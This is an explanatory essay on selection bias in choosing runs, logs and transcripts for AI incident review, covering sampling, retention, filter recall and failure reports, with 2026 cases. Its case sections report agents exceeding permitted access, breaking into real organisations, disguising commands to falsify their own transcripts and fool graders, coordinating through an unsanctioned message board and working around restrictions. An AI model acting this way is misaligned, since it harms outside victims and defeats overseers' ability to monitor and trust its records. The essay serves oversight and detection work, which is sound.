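# Selection bias in choosing logs and transcripts for AI incident review

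## How AI failures are found in logs, and where selection enters

In an AI incident review, people examine an AI system's past activity to learn what went wrong, how often it happened, and whether there are more cases. They work from records made while the system was running. There are usually far more records than people can read, so reviewers read only some of them, and how they choose those records determines which failures they find. Hospitals face the same problem when they count medical errors from staff reports, as do lawyers who search a company's email for evidence. In AI, the problem has grown with the spread of agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

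### Runs, logs and transcripts

A run is one complete execution of an AI system on one task or conversation, such as a customer's chat with an airline's support bot or an agent's ten-hour attempt to repair a piece of software. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the constraints and the list of tools. Execution is a loop in which the model writes something, often with its reasoning, and calls a tool, whose result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop ends when the agent finishes or hits a limit, which may take a handful of tool calls or thousands of steps. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade.

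A log is any machine record of what a system did, such as tool calls, network traffic or error messages. A transcript is the step-by-step record of one run: its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for all of these records, including transcripts, but separate terms are useful because a reviewer may have a run's network log but not its transcript.

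A test run's grade gives little information about what happened, so reading only the failed runs is not enough. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent fails whether it makes a small syntax error or deletes a whole branch of the code, and that an agent can pass by looking up the answer online. When they examined the logs of 13 models on a customer-service test, they found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five of its attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. A low score can also result partly from refusals. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts.

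### Who reviews, and why nobody reads everything

Developers review their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, as reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Government institutes, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, review transcripts of the tests they run. They have begun to share methods, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the centre's part in the guide by Dubois and colleagues. Outside evaluators review transcripts by agreement with a developer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents, gave over a thousand transcripts to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for their *Brief independent investigation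 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

These reviewers have access to different records. A developer can in principle search everything it kept. An institute has its own tests but may know little about how the same model behaves with customers. An outside evaluator has only what the developer hands over, so the developer has already made a selection before the evaluator makes its own.

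All of them have too much to read. In the AISI study, agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. One run that Anthropic examined in September 2026 contained 1,881 actions. Even at 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need 25,000 hours to read 100,000 transcripts, or about 14 years of full-time work.

Reviewers usually have software read the logs first. CAISI (2025) judged it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating, so it had several AI models score each one and reported the detections in which their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Kirgis and colleagues concede that it can be prohibitively expensive to have the strongest models go repeatedly through transcripts of a million tokens (word fragments). Even when an AI reviewer reads everything, selection remains, because it passes only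 a small part to people. A filter is any rule or model that marks some runs for attention, such as an AI reviewer or a keyword search, and a run it marks is a flagged run.

### Where a run can drop out

Between an agent's failure and a reader's learning of it, the run can drop out at seven points.

1. Nobody recorded it. Logging may have been off, or may have captured only part of the run. What an agent saw comes partly from the test, partly from the surrounding software and partly from the model's provider, so reviewers can struggle to piece it together. A record may also be false: in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran.
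2. Somebody deleted it. Companies delete logs to save storage or to protect users' privacy. The earliest incidents that Anthropic found in late July 2026 dated from April, and a company that kept its logs for 60 days would have lost them.
3. The reviewers left it out of the pool. The pool is the full set of runs from which a review selects (statisticians call it the sampling frame). Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs when they prepare their database, which is ordinary tidying, but a run that broke off may be the one in which the agent broke something.
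4. The filter did not flag it. The same guide describes a search for refusals with the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which missed agents that refused in other words. A filter may also be switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one internal setting disabled both the blocking and the logging, so that no flagged traffic reached a reviewer, although the raw transcripts remained.
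5. Nobody read it, or nobody read enough of it. A filter may flag more runs than the reviewers have time for. To cover more ground, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, and a failure in the middle can then escape.
6. Somebody misread it. Anthropic withdrew part of its July reading of its own incidents in September, because it had leaned too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.
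7. Nobody published it. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

Small losses compound across the seven points. If each point lost a tenth of the failures that reached it, only 48% would get through to the public account.

Missing runs distort a review more when a run's chance of dropping out depends on what went wrong in it, as when reviewers discard crashed runs or a filter reacts to error messages. If a disk fault instead destroys a tenth of the logs at random, the review will find about a tenth fewer failures, but the share of runs that failed and the proportions of each kind of failure will hardly change. Losses at the first three points happen before there is a pool to select from, so careful selection later can't repair them.

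### Selection bias in an invented pool

Selection bias is a gap between the failures in the reviewed set and those in the pool, caused by how runs were chosen for review. It distorts both the rate of failure and the mix of failures. Chance can also produce a gap, because a random sample, in which each run is drawn by chance with a known probability, will rarely match the pool exactly. That gap tends to shrink as the sample grows, but selection bias remains if the additional runs are chosen by the same rule.

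In a real review nobody knows how many failures the pool contains, so the effect of selection is easiest to see in an invented pool. This one has 100,000 runs, of which 600 contain a failure, so the prevalence (the share of runs that contain a failure) is 0.6%. Of the 600 failures, 400 are loud, meaning they leave an error message or a user complaint. Another 150 are quiet, because the agent wrongly reports success. The last 50 are unforeseen, meaning nobody has thought of that kind of failure or written a search for it.

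A filter flags 2,000 of the runs. Of these, 380 are loud failures, 20 are quiet ones and none are unforeseen. The other 1,600 are false alarms.

| Kind of failure | In the pool | In flagged runs | Recall | Share of failures in the pool | Share of failures in flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 400 | 380 | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Quiet | 150 | 20 | 13% | 25% | 5% |
| Unforeseen | 50 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
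| All | 600 | 400 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The filter's flag rate is the share of all runs in the pool that it flags, here 2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%. (The first scan in Anthropic's widest search flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%.) Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures, here 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all real failures that the filter flags, here 400 out of 600, or 67%. A reviewer can calculate the flag rate by counting runs and precision by reading the flagged ones, but can't calculate recall from the flagged runs alone, because it also depends on how many failures the filter missed.

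A reviewer who reads all 2,000 flagged runs finds failures in 20% of them, while the failure rate in the whole pool is about 0.6%. Few people would confuse these rates when they are stated together. A subtler mistake is to divide the 400 known failures by all 100,000 runs and report 0.4% as the pool's failure rate. This estimate is a third too low because it counts every unflagged run as a success.

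The mix of flagged failures differs from the mix in the pool because the filter catches some kinds of failure more reliably than others. A kind's share of the flagged failures equals its share of the pool times the filter's recall for that kind, divided by the overall recall. For quiet failures this gives 25% × 13.3% ÷ 66.7%, or 5%. For loud failures it gives 95%. Someone who read only the flagged runs would therefore think 95% of failures were loud, when 67% are, and would have no reason to suspect that the unforeseen kind exists. Of the 200 failures the filter missed, 130 are quiet, 50 are unforeseen and 20 are loud. An engineering team that set its priorities by the flagged runs would spend nearly all its effort on error handling and very little on agents that misreport their own work.

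If someone refined this filter until it flagged the same 400 failures and no false alarms, precision would rise from 20% to 100% and reviewers would save a great deal of time, but recall and the distorted mix of failures would not change.

The filter also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose an update to the agent turns 200 of the loud failures into quiet ones, because the agent now reports success where it used to stop with an error. The pool still holds 600 failures. If the filter's recall for each kind stays the same, it now catches 190 loud failures and about 47 quiet ones, for a total of 237 instead of 400. Reviewers would see 41% fewer failures, even though the update prevented none and made a third of the 600 harder to notice.

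### Three questions that need different selections

How much this matters depends on what the review is for. Some reviews only have to establish whether a certain failure occurs at all. One confirmed case shows that it does, however reviewers found it, so it makes sense to use a targeted sample of runs chosen because something suggests they contain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. They advise designing the search to miss as few cases as possible and tolerating false alarms, because such deletions are rare and people can check each suspected case by hand.

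*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) used a similar approach to select 20 transcripts of coding agents for reading. Twelve were picked by hand, mostly for striking features such as a sharp drop in performance or a jump in cost, and eight were chosen from 115 failing runs with the help of a language model. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an agent fails, but they cannot show how often it fails. A targeted search that finds nothing also does not prove that a failure never occurs, as the 50 unforeseen cases in the invented pool show.

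To estimate how often a failure occurs, reviewers need a random sample, or at least one in which they know each run's probability of selection. A random sample of 2,000 runs from the invented pool would contain only about 12 failures, compared with 400 in the flagged set. But on average eight of the 12 would be loud, three quiet and one unforeseen, which is close to the true mix. A study can also sample at random without relying on the frequencies it finds. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for a user, drew 200 runs uniformly at random, called the reading exploratory, and supported each reported failure with a controlled analysis rather than with how often it had turned up.

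A selection made for one of these purposes is easily reused for another. For example, reviewers may search for cases of a problem and find 400, and someone may later quote that number as a measure of how common the problem is. One protection is to pre-specify the selection, which means fixing it in writing, along with the question it is meant to answer, before anyone reads the material.

The hardest thing for reviewers to establish is whether they have found every case, and it matters most when each case has a victim. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July 2026 had noticed the intrusion into its systems, so any victim that the review missed might never have found out. Such reviews need a search with high recall, followed by a check for cases it missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of the runs that a filter did not flag. A random sample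 of this kind is an unflagged sample, and lawyers call the procedure an elusion test. Even a perfect result would cover only the runs in the pool being searched. In the invented pool, 200 of the 98,000 unflagged runs are failures, or one in 490, so a reviewer could read several hundred unflagged runs and find no failures even though 200 remain.

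## Establishing which runs were recorded, kept and included

A pool can hold only runs that were recorded and not since deleted. Before deciding what to read, a reviewer has to find out how runs were recorded, how long the operator kept the recordings, and who decided which ones belonged in the pool. Runs lost at this stage are easy to overlook because they leave nothing to read.

### Sampling at the moment of recording

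Large online services use tracing systems, which follow one request, such as a web search, through all the computers that handle it. Engineers call the record of one request a trace, and they usually keep only a sample of traces to save storage and processing time. The same software can record AI agents, storing each run as one trace, and its sampling rule then determines which runs a reviewer can see.

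The simplest rule is to decide whether to record a request when it starts, which engineers call head sampling. Google's tracing system, Dapper, worked this way, and its first production version kept an average of one request in 1,024, according to Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*. Because the system chooses before anything has gone wrong, failures make up the same share of the sample as of all requests, apart from chance, but the sample may contain very few of them. Sampling at Dapper's rate would keep about 98 of the 100,000 runs in the invented pool. There would be a 56% chance of keeping none of the 600 failures, and a 95% chance of keeping none of the 50 unforeseen ones.

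Sigelman and colleagues defended low sampling rates by arguing that, in a busy service, any pattern worth noticing will come up thousands of times. They acknowledged that services with less traffic need higher rates. Serious AI incidents are often too rare for this argument to hold. Anthropic's July 2026 review found six runs of concern among 141,006. Sampling one run in 1,024 would have had about a 0.6% chance of keeping any of the six.

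The unit of sampling also matters. Dapper keeps or drops each trace as a whole, but an operator who samples an agent's calls to the model separately gets only fragments of a run. Keeping a tenth of the calls from a run of 1,881 actions would leave about 188 scattered calls, and nobody could follow what the agent did from those.

Other systems wait until a request has ended before deciding whether to keep its record, which engineers call tail sampling. The documentation of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for such records, describes rules that keep every trace containing an error, or every trace that took unusually long. These rules suit engineers looking for crashes and delays, but they work badly for finding an agent that wrongly reports success, because its run ends normally. They can also miss an agent that reaches a system it should have been unable to reach, because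 the connection is logged as successful.

Suppose that 300 of the 400 loud failures in the invented pool ended in an error and the other 100 led only to user complaints. A rule that kept only runs with errors would save 300 failures, all of them loud. Tail sampling discards the other runs, so reviewers could not go back and sample them, as they could if an equally one-sided filter were applied to stored runs. If the operator also kept a random 1% of the runs without errors, about three of the remaining 300 failures would survive. Each would represent about a hundred failures, and the three would be the only stored evidence that failures occur without errors.

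Long runs are also a problem for tail sampling. By default, the OpenTelemetry component that does tail sampling waits 30 seconds after a trace begins, then decides whether to keep it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At the default setting, the component would have decided whether to keep each run based on only its first 30 seconds.

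A third design records everything for a short time and chooses later what to keep. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built one such system, Hindsight, described in *The Benefit of Hindsight*. Each computer writes its trace data into a local buffer, where newer data eventually overwrites it. When part of the service detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay, Hindsight follows markers left by the request and collects the data from every computer involved before it is overwritten. This catches rare problems that head sampling would probably miss, if a symptom appears in time. The AI incidents of 2026 came to light days or months after they began, by which time such a buffer would have overwritten their trace data.

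Settings for particular groups of users can leave larger gaps in the logs than a sampling rule. The Next Web reported that an internal Anthropic setting switched off the logging of flagged requests for roughly 50,000 contractors, who produced about 133 million exchanges. A reviewer who counted flagged exchanges in that traffic would have found none, just as if the contractors had never asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic could still use one of its models to examine the raw transcripts afterwards, but an operator that stores only the output of its filters could not.

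### Deletion, privacy and the duty to keep logs

Logs have to be kept at least as long as it takes someone to notice that something went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents misbehaved between July 25 and 28, 2026, and a security alert came on July 28. Anthropic found incidents from April only in late July, and one from January only in August. Anthropic said it began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, so the delay depended partly on when another company had an incident and chose to disclose it.

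Deletion by age removes failures and successes alike within any given month, so the runs that remain still give a fair picture of the months they cover. But it also removes the records of whole generations of models. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a company that had kept no records from before the spring could not have compared that model with its successors.

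Privacy limits remove runs less evenly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a company can't store every conversation indefinitely in case it is needed later. Some AI companies also offer business customers contracts under which the company stores no prompts or answers, and users can delete their own chats. Customers with sensitive work have the most reason to choose such terms. The remaining runs therefore come disproportionately from the developer's own tests and from users who don't mind being recorded. Developers can partly remedy this by keeping a record of each run's identifier, date, model, tools used and how it ended after deleting its content. Reviewers can't diagnose a failure from such a record, but they can use it to count the missing runs.

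The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both duties cover only logs under that party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. The rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

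These duties will be of limited help to incident reviewers. The Act requires a record of events, but this need not be a full transcript or include the model's written reasoning. The list of high-risk uses does not include general coding agents. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI reported in the summer of 2026 all arose in tests. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would also have destroyed the transcript of the January incident by the end of July, before Anthropic found it in August.

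A reviewer's first instruction should be to stop scheduled deletion on every system that might be involved. Lawyers call this a legal hold. It is worth doing before the scope of the review is settled, because the oldest logs may expire during that discussion.

### Damaged and falsified records

A transcript that survives can still be wrong. The best evidence of this comes from Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword search, so they could check one record against the other.

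The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done, so they estimated that they held a bit over 90% of the activity. A set of transcripts can therefore include nearly all the relevant agents and still omit some of their actions.

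Part of the loss came from resets of containers, the isolated software environments in which the agents worked. A reset returned the container to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, although messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board. Other transcripts broke off early, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish how many. They also found that a large share of the agents in two batches, launched at different times, stopped early on July 12, and they did not know why. When a transcript stops, a reviewer can't tell from the transcript alone whether the agent stopped too.

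Agents had disguised commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%, so some records were false. The investigators expected the true share to be somewhat higher, because the AI classifier they used to count the cases had missed several, including one by the agent that started the message board. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger falsification and found none, but could not rule it out, since successful falsification would be hard to see.

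The damage was not random. Agents damaged records while trying to deceive the program that graded them, and several apparently crashed their own machines during early experiments. The runs with the worst records were therefore more likely to be the ones a reviewer most needed to read, and discarding incomplete transcripts would have removed some of the strongest evidence. It is better to mark damaged transcripts, keep them in the pool, and examine them more closely because of the damage.

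Agents could also have tampered with the message board. By July 19 they had obtained administrator rights over computers that hosted it, and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, because no attempt to edit or delete a message had succeeded in the transcripts they scanned, but they had no transcripts from those last days. A log is safest if the system under review can't write to it and it is copied as soon as an incident becomes known.

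The dates an investigation covers also limit which runs it can include. OpenAI set the scope as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. The investigators could describe one week in detail but could not tell whether it was typical.

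### Anthropic's three searches, July to September 2026

Anthropic searched for the same kind of incident three times in about seven weeks, using a different pool of runs each time. All the incidents it found occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave it access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

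The first review began on July 23, 2026. It covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which, as Anthropic put it, Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in six runs. In one, four runs of the same exercise attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

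This pool was enough to show that such incidents had happened and to identify victims whom the company could warn, but not to show that there were only three. Anthropic had to decide which runs might have had internet access, and it was investigating because it had been wrong about this. Until that week, neither it nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. In September the company described the same pool more cautiously, as transcripts in which it had "believed" that Claude could have had access.

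Three incidents also could not show how models differ. In July, Anthropic observed that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against firm conclusions. It later restarted that model from various points in the same run, and the model continued the attack in most of these attempts. Anthropic then suggested that the search had found a lucky run.

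Anthropic relied on an agentic search in July, in which AI agents look for the relevant material, so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the agents had missed, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. It scanned this set in a second search and found a fourth incident, the one from January, in a single run, which brought the totals to four incidents and seven runs.

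More careful reading in July could not have found the fourth incident, because it was not in the material being read. A second list of transcripts, drawn up for a different purpose, exposed the gap. The new set also consisted of cybersecurity tests with internet access, so it could not show whether similar incidents had happened in other kinds of work.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, logs of subagents (agents started by another agent), and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and, Anthropic reported,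 no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much stronger evidence than the July result, because the pool no longer depended on anyone's belief about which tests were connected. But the first scan looked for internet access, so it was not designed to find harm done entirely inside the company's own systems. Finding the four known incidents again is only modestly reassuring, since they were alike and their discovery had prompted the search. The second stage also depended on an AI reviewer, and one type of monitor that Anthropic tested had missed the malicious package incident.

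The pool also left out AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5, which took place on AISI's own systems and which the September report explicitly excludes. A developer that searches all its own transcripts can still miss what its model did on another organization's systems.

The September finding was also limited to incidents "of similar or worse severity." In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents, so they do not contradict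 the September finding, but they show that other things had gone wrong outside its scope.

Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses part of the problem by giving the investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. They can therefore check whether the pool omits relevant transcripts, as well as review those it contains. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which transcripts were in the pool, although it supplied more when the investigators pointed out gaps.

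### How the choice of pool changes a rate

The July figure of six runs in 141,006 is 0.004%, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. That is 21%, almost 5,000 times the July rate. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the rate at which Claude attacks real systems.

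| Pool | Runs or transcripts | Runs with a known case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, September search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |

Between July and September, the number of known runs at Anthropic rose from six to seven, while the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work in which this kind of incident was unlikely or impossible, and not because of Claude's behaviour. The unit had also changed from runs to transcripts, and a single run that starts several subagents may produce several transcripts.

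AISI's 43 runs, by contrast, all gave the model an opportunity. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic used an even narrower pool of runs, from a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In those runs, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

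The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted six runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts, and its most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code that a human maintainer refused. AISI would probably have counted fewer than nine under Anthropic's July definition, and Anthropic might have counted more than six under AISI's. AISI had also reviewed all its runs, using automated scans and expert reading, whereas Anthropic had relied on a quick search of a far larger pool and missed at least one case.

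AISI's nine runs were also not independent evidence. One agent left public messages, reusable accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If the first agent had behaved, some of the later ones might have too. A reviewer can therefore learn less about how often a model misbehaves from 43 runs that can influence one another than from 43 isolated runs.

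The right denominator depends on the question. To estimate how dangerous it is to give Mythos 5 an open connection and a nearly impossible hacking task, a reviewer should look at runs of that kind, for which 21% is a rough, high-variance answer. All of a company's tests are the right pool for finding how much of its testing has harmed outsiders. In either case, readers need to see how the pool was defined beside the rate. For a specific failure, the most useful denominator is usually the number of runs in which it could have occurred. That number is also the hardest to establish, as Anthropic discovered when it tried to list the runs with internet access.

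### Checks to make before selecting runs

The reviewer should first list every place where the model or agent runs, including tests, training, internal tools, contractors' accounts, customers' products and outside laboratories. For each one, the reviewer needs to know who holds the logs, whether they include full transcripts, how they are sampled, when they are deleted, and whether the agent could alter them. The people who run a system can answer most of these questions, but they are less reliable about what the system can reach. For example, Anthropic and its partner both believed that their exercises were sealed. To find out whether an agent had internet access, someone should test the connection or check the network logs.

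Next, the reviewer should compare the number of runs in the pool with a count from a source that does not depend on the same logging software. The scheduler, the program that launches runs, keeps its own list of them. Bills for model use show how much text the model processed. Network logs show connections to the outside. A connection that matches no transcript points to a missing one. AISI learned of its incident when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Nobody had yet read the agent's transcript. Where no full count exists, a reviewer can draw events at random from an outside record and look for each one in the transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues did.

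Suppose the scheduler shows that 104,000 runs started, but the invented pool holds only 100,000, of which 600 failed. If none of the missing 4,000 runs failed, the true failure rate is 600 out of 104,000, or 0.58%. If all of them failed, it is 4,600 out of 104,000, or 4.4%. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, but missing runs often fail more than others. If a tenth of the missing runs failed, there would be 1,000 failures instead of 600, and the rate would be just under 1%. A 4% gap in the records could therefore leave out 40% of the failures. Breaking the gap down by date, system and how the runs ended will often show whether this is likely. Losing 4,000 runs in one afternoon suggests a logging fault, but losses scattered among runs that ended abruptly are more worrying.

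The third check is a written list of exclusions, with a number and a reason for each. In this example, it might show that 1,500 runs were never logged, 1,500 had passed their deletion date, and the reviewers removed 1,000 because the transcripts were incomplete. Together, these 4,000 runs account for the whole gap. Nobody can read the first two groups, but the reviewers can read a random sample of the incomplete transcripts before leaving them out.

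The list should also record exclusions that involve no deletion, such as the dates covered, the kinds of test left out, other organisations' systems, and the severity below which reviewers did not report a case.

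## Using failure reports as the way in

Once the logs are safe, the easiest way to choose what to read is to start with runs that somebody has complained about. A failure report is a notice that something seems to have gone wrong, such as a customer's complaint, an engineer's message to a colleague, or an email from a company whose server an agent has entered. It gives the reviewer a run to open, or at least a date and a system to look at. Runs chosen this way form a targeted sample, selected in effect by the people who reported the failures, who have usually never seen a log.

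### From failure to report

A failure produces a report only if five things happen. It has to affect someone. That person has to notice, and has to connect the trouble with the AI system instead of blaming a clerk, a slow website or their own mistake. They need a channel, such as a complaint form or the address of a security team, and they have to bother to use it. As a formula:

reported failures = N × a × n × t × c × u

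N is the number of failures, a is the share that affect someone, n is the share that the person notices, t is the share that the person attributes to the AI, c is the share for which a reporting channel exists, and u is the share for which the person uses it. Each share is a fraction of the failures that remain after the previous step.

Suppose a customer-service agent has two faults. In 50 runs a month it answers in a language the customer can't read, and in 1,000 it refunds slightly less than the company owes.

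| | Wrong language | Refund too small |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per month | 50 | 1,000 |
| Affects someone | 100% | 90% |
| Customer notices | 100% | 5% |
| Customer blames the AI | 90% | 40% |
| Customer has a channel | 80% | 80% |
| Customer uses it | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of a report | 36% | 0.36% |
| Expected reports per month | 18 | 3.6 |

The refund fault is 20 times as common as the language fault but produces a fifth as many reports. A manager relying on the reports would think the language fault made up 83% of the failures, when it makes up less than 5%. Most of the distortion arises because the language fault is 20 times as likely to be noticed. Smaller differences at the other steps multiply the distortion by another factor of five.

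Reviewers who knew these shares could divide 3.6 reports by 0.36% to get back to the 1,000 failures. But they rarely know the shares, and the result depends heavily on the smallest one. If 10% of customers noticed a short refund instead of 5%, the same 3.6 reports would imply only 500 failures. This method also can't estimate how common a kind of failure is if nobody has reported it.

Report counts can also change when the agent has not. Suppose the company puts a complaint button beside every refund, so that every customer has a way to complain and half of those who could complain do so. Expected reports of small refunds then rise from 3.6 to 9 a month, which makes the agent seem much worse than before.

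The formula counts each failure once, but dozens of people may complain about the same run, and some will complain about things the AI didn't do. Reviewers should therefore match reports to runs before counting.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's searches between July and September 2026 found four incidents, none of which had been reported to it. The two victims it could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, but two organisations are too few to estimate how often victims notice. Even if half of all victims did, there would be a one in four chance that neither of these two had.

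There are reasons to expect a low rate, though. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a server accepts requests) that didn't require a login. An organisation that leaves such openings may also monitor its systems poorly, so the easiest victims may be the least likely to complain. A victim who noticed would probably suspect an ordinary hacker. When Claude published its malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. That limited the damage, but it was Anthropic's own review that later connected the package with Claude, and Anthropic then informed the PyPI team.

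Something similar happened with a false police tip, one of the cases behind Anthropic's October report on milder misbehaviour. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police looked it up only after Anthropic told them about it on October 7, 81 days later.

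Marking the tip as spam kept it from wasting a detective's time, but it also meant that no detective would read it, find it odd and ask where it came from. In both cases, a safeguard at the receiving end worked, which made a report to the developer less likely. Even a detective who had read the tip might not have suspected an AI, since people send false tips too.

The other behaviours in the October report were, if anything, less likely to draw a complaint. A server's owner would probably mistake an agent that exploited a software flaw for an ordinary intruder. When an agent takes data without the required token or fee, the site's records may show only a normal download. Outsiders may not know about the tool limits that Claude bypassed with link shorteners. Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction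 when it can't complete the task as given. Such an agent often delivers what its user asked for, so the user has little reason to complain, despite being best placed to do so.

Anthropic presented all these cases as behaviour it had observed during its own evaluations and internal use, and it notified each government agency involved. In the Philadelphia case, the police confirmed that they hadn't known about it. The notices alone don't show whether anyone at the other agencies had already seen something strange.

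Laws that require companies to report incidents help mainly with the last step. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so neither shortens the weeks or months before anyone notices it.

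### Public collections of incidents

Several organisations collect incidents that have become public. Each entry has passed through the five steps above, and then a journalist or a company had to publish it. A change in the number of entries per year may therefore not reflect a change in the number of incidents.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which its editors review, and groups articles and documents about the same event under one entry. One entry covers Claude Mythos Preview's escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It includes news articles and Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. If Anthropic had left the escape out of the system card, there would probably have been no articles and no entry.

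Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 of the database's incidents and 4,743 related reports. They accepted the criticism that the database's reliance on the media limits what it can teach about how systems fail in practice, and used it instead to study how developers, victims and lawmakers respond once a failure is public. That question requires publicised incidents, so the reliance on media coverage is not a flaw for this purpose.

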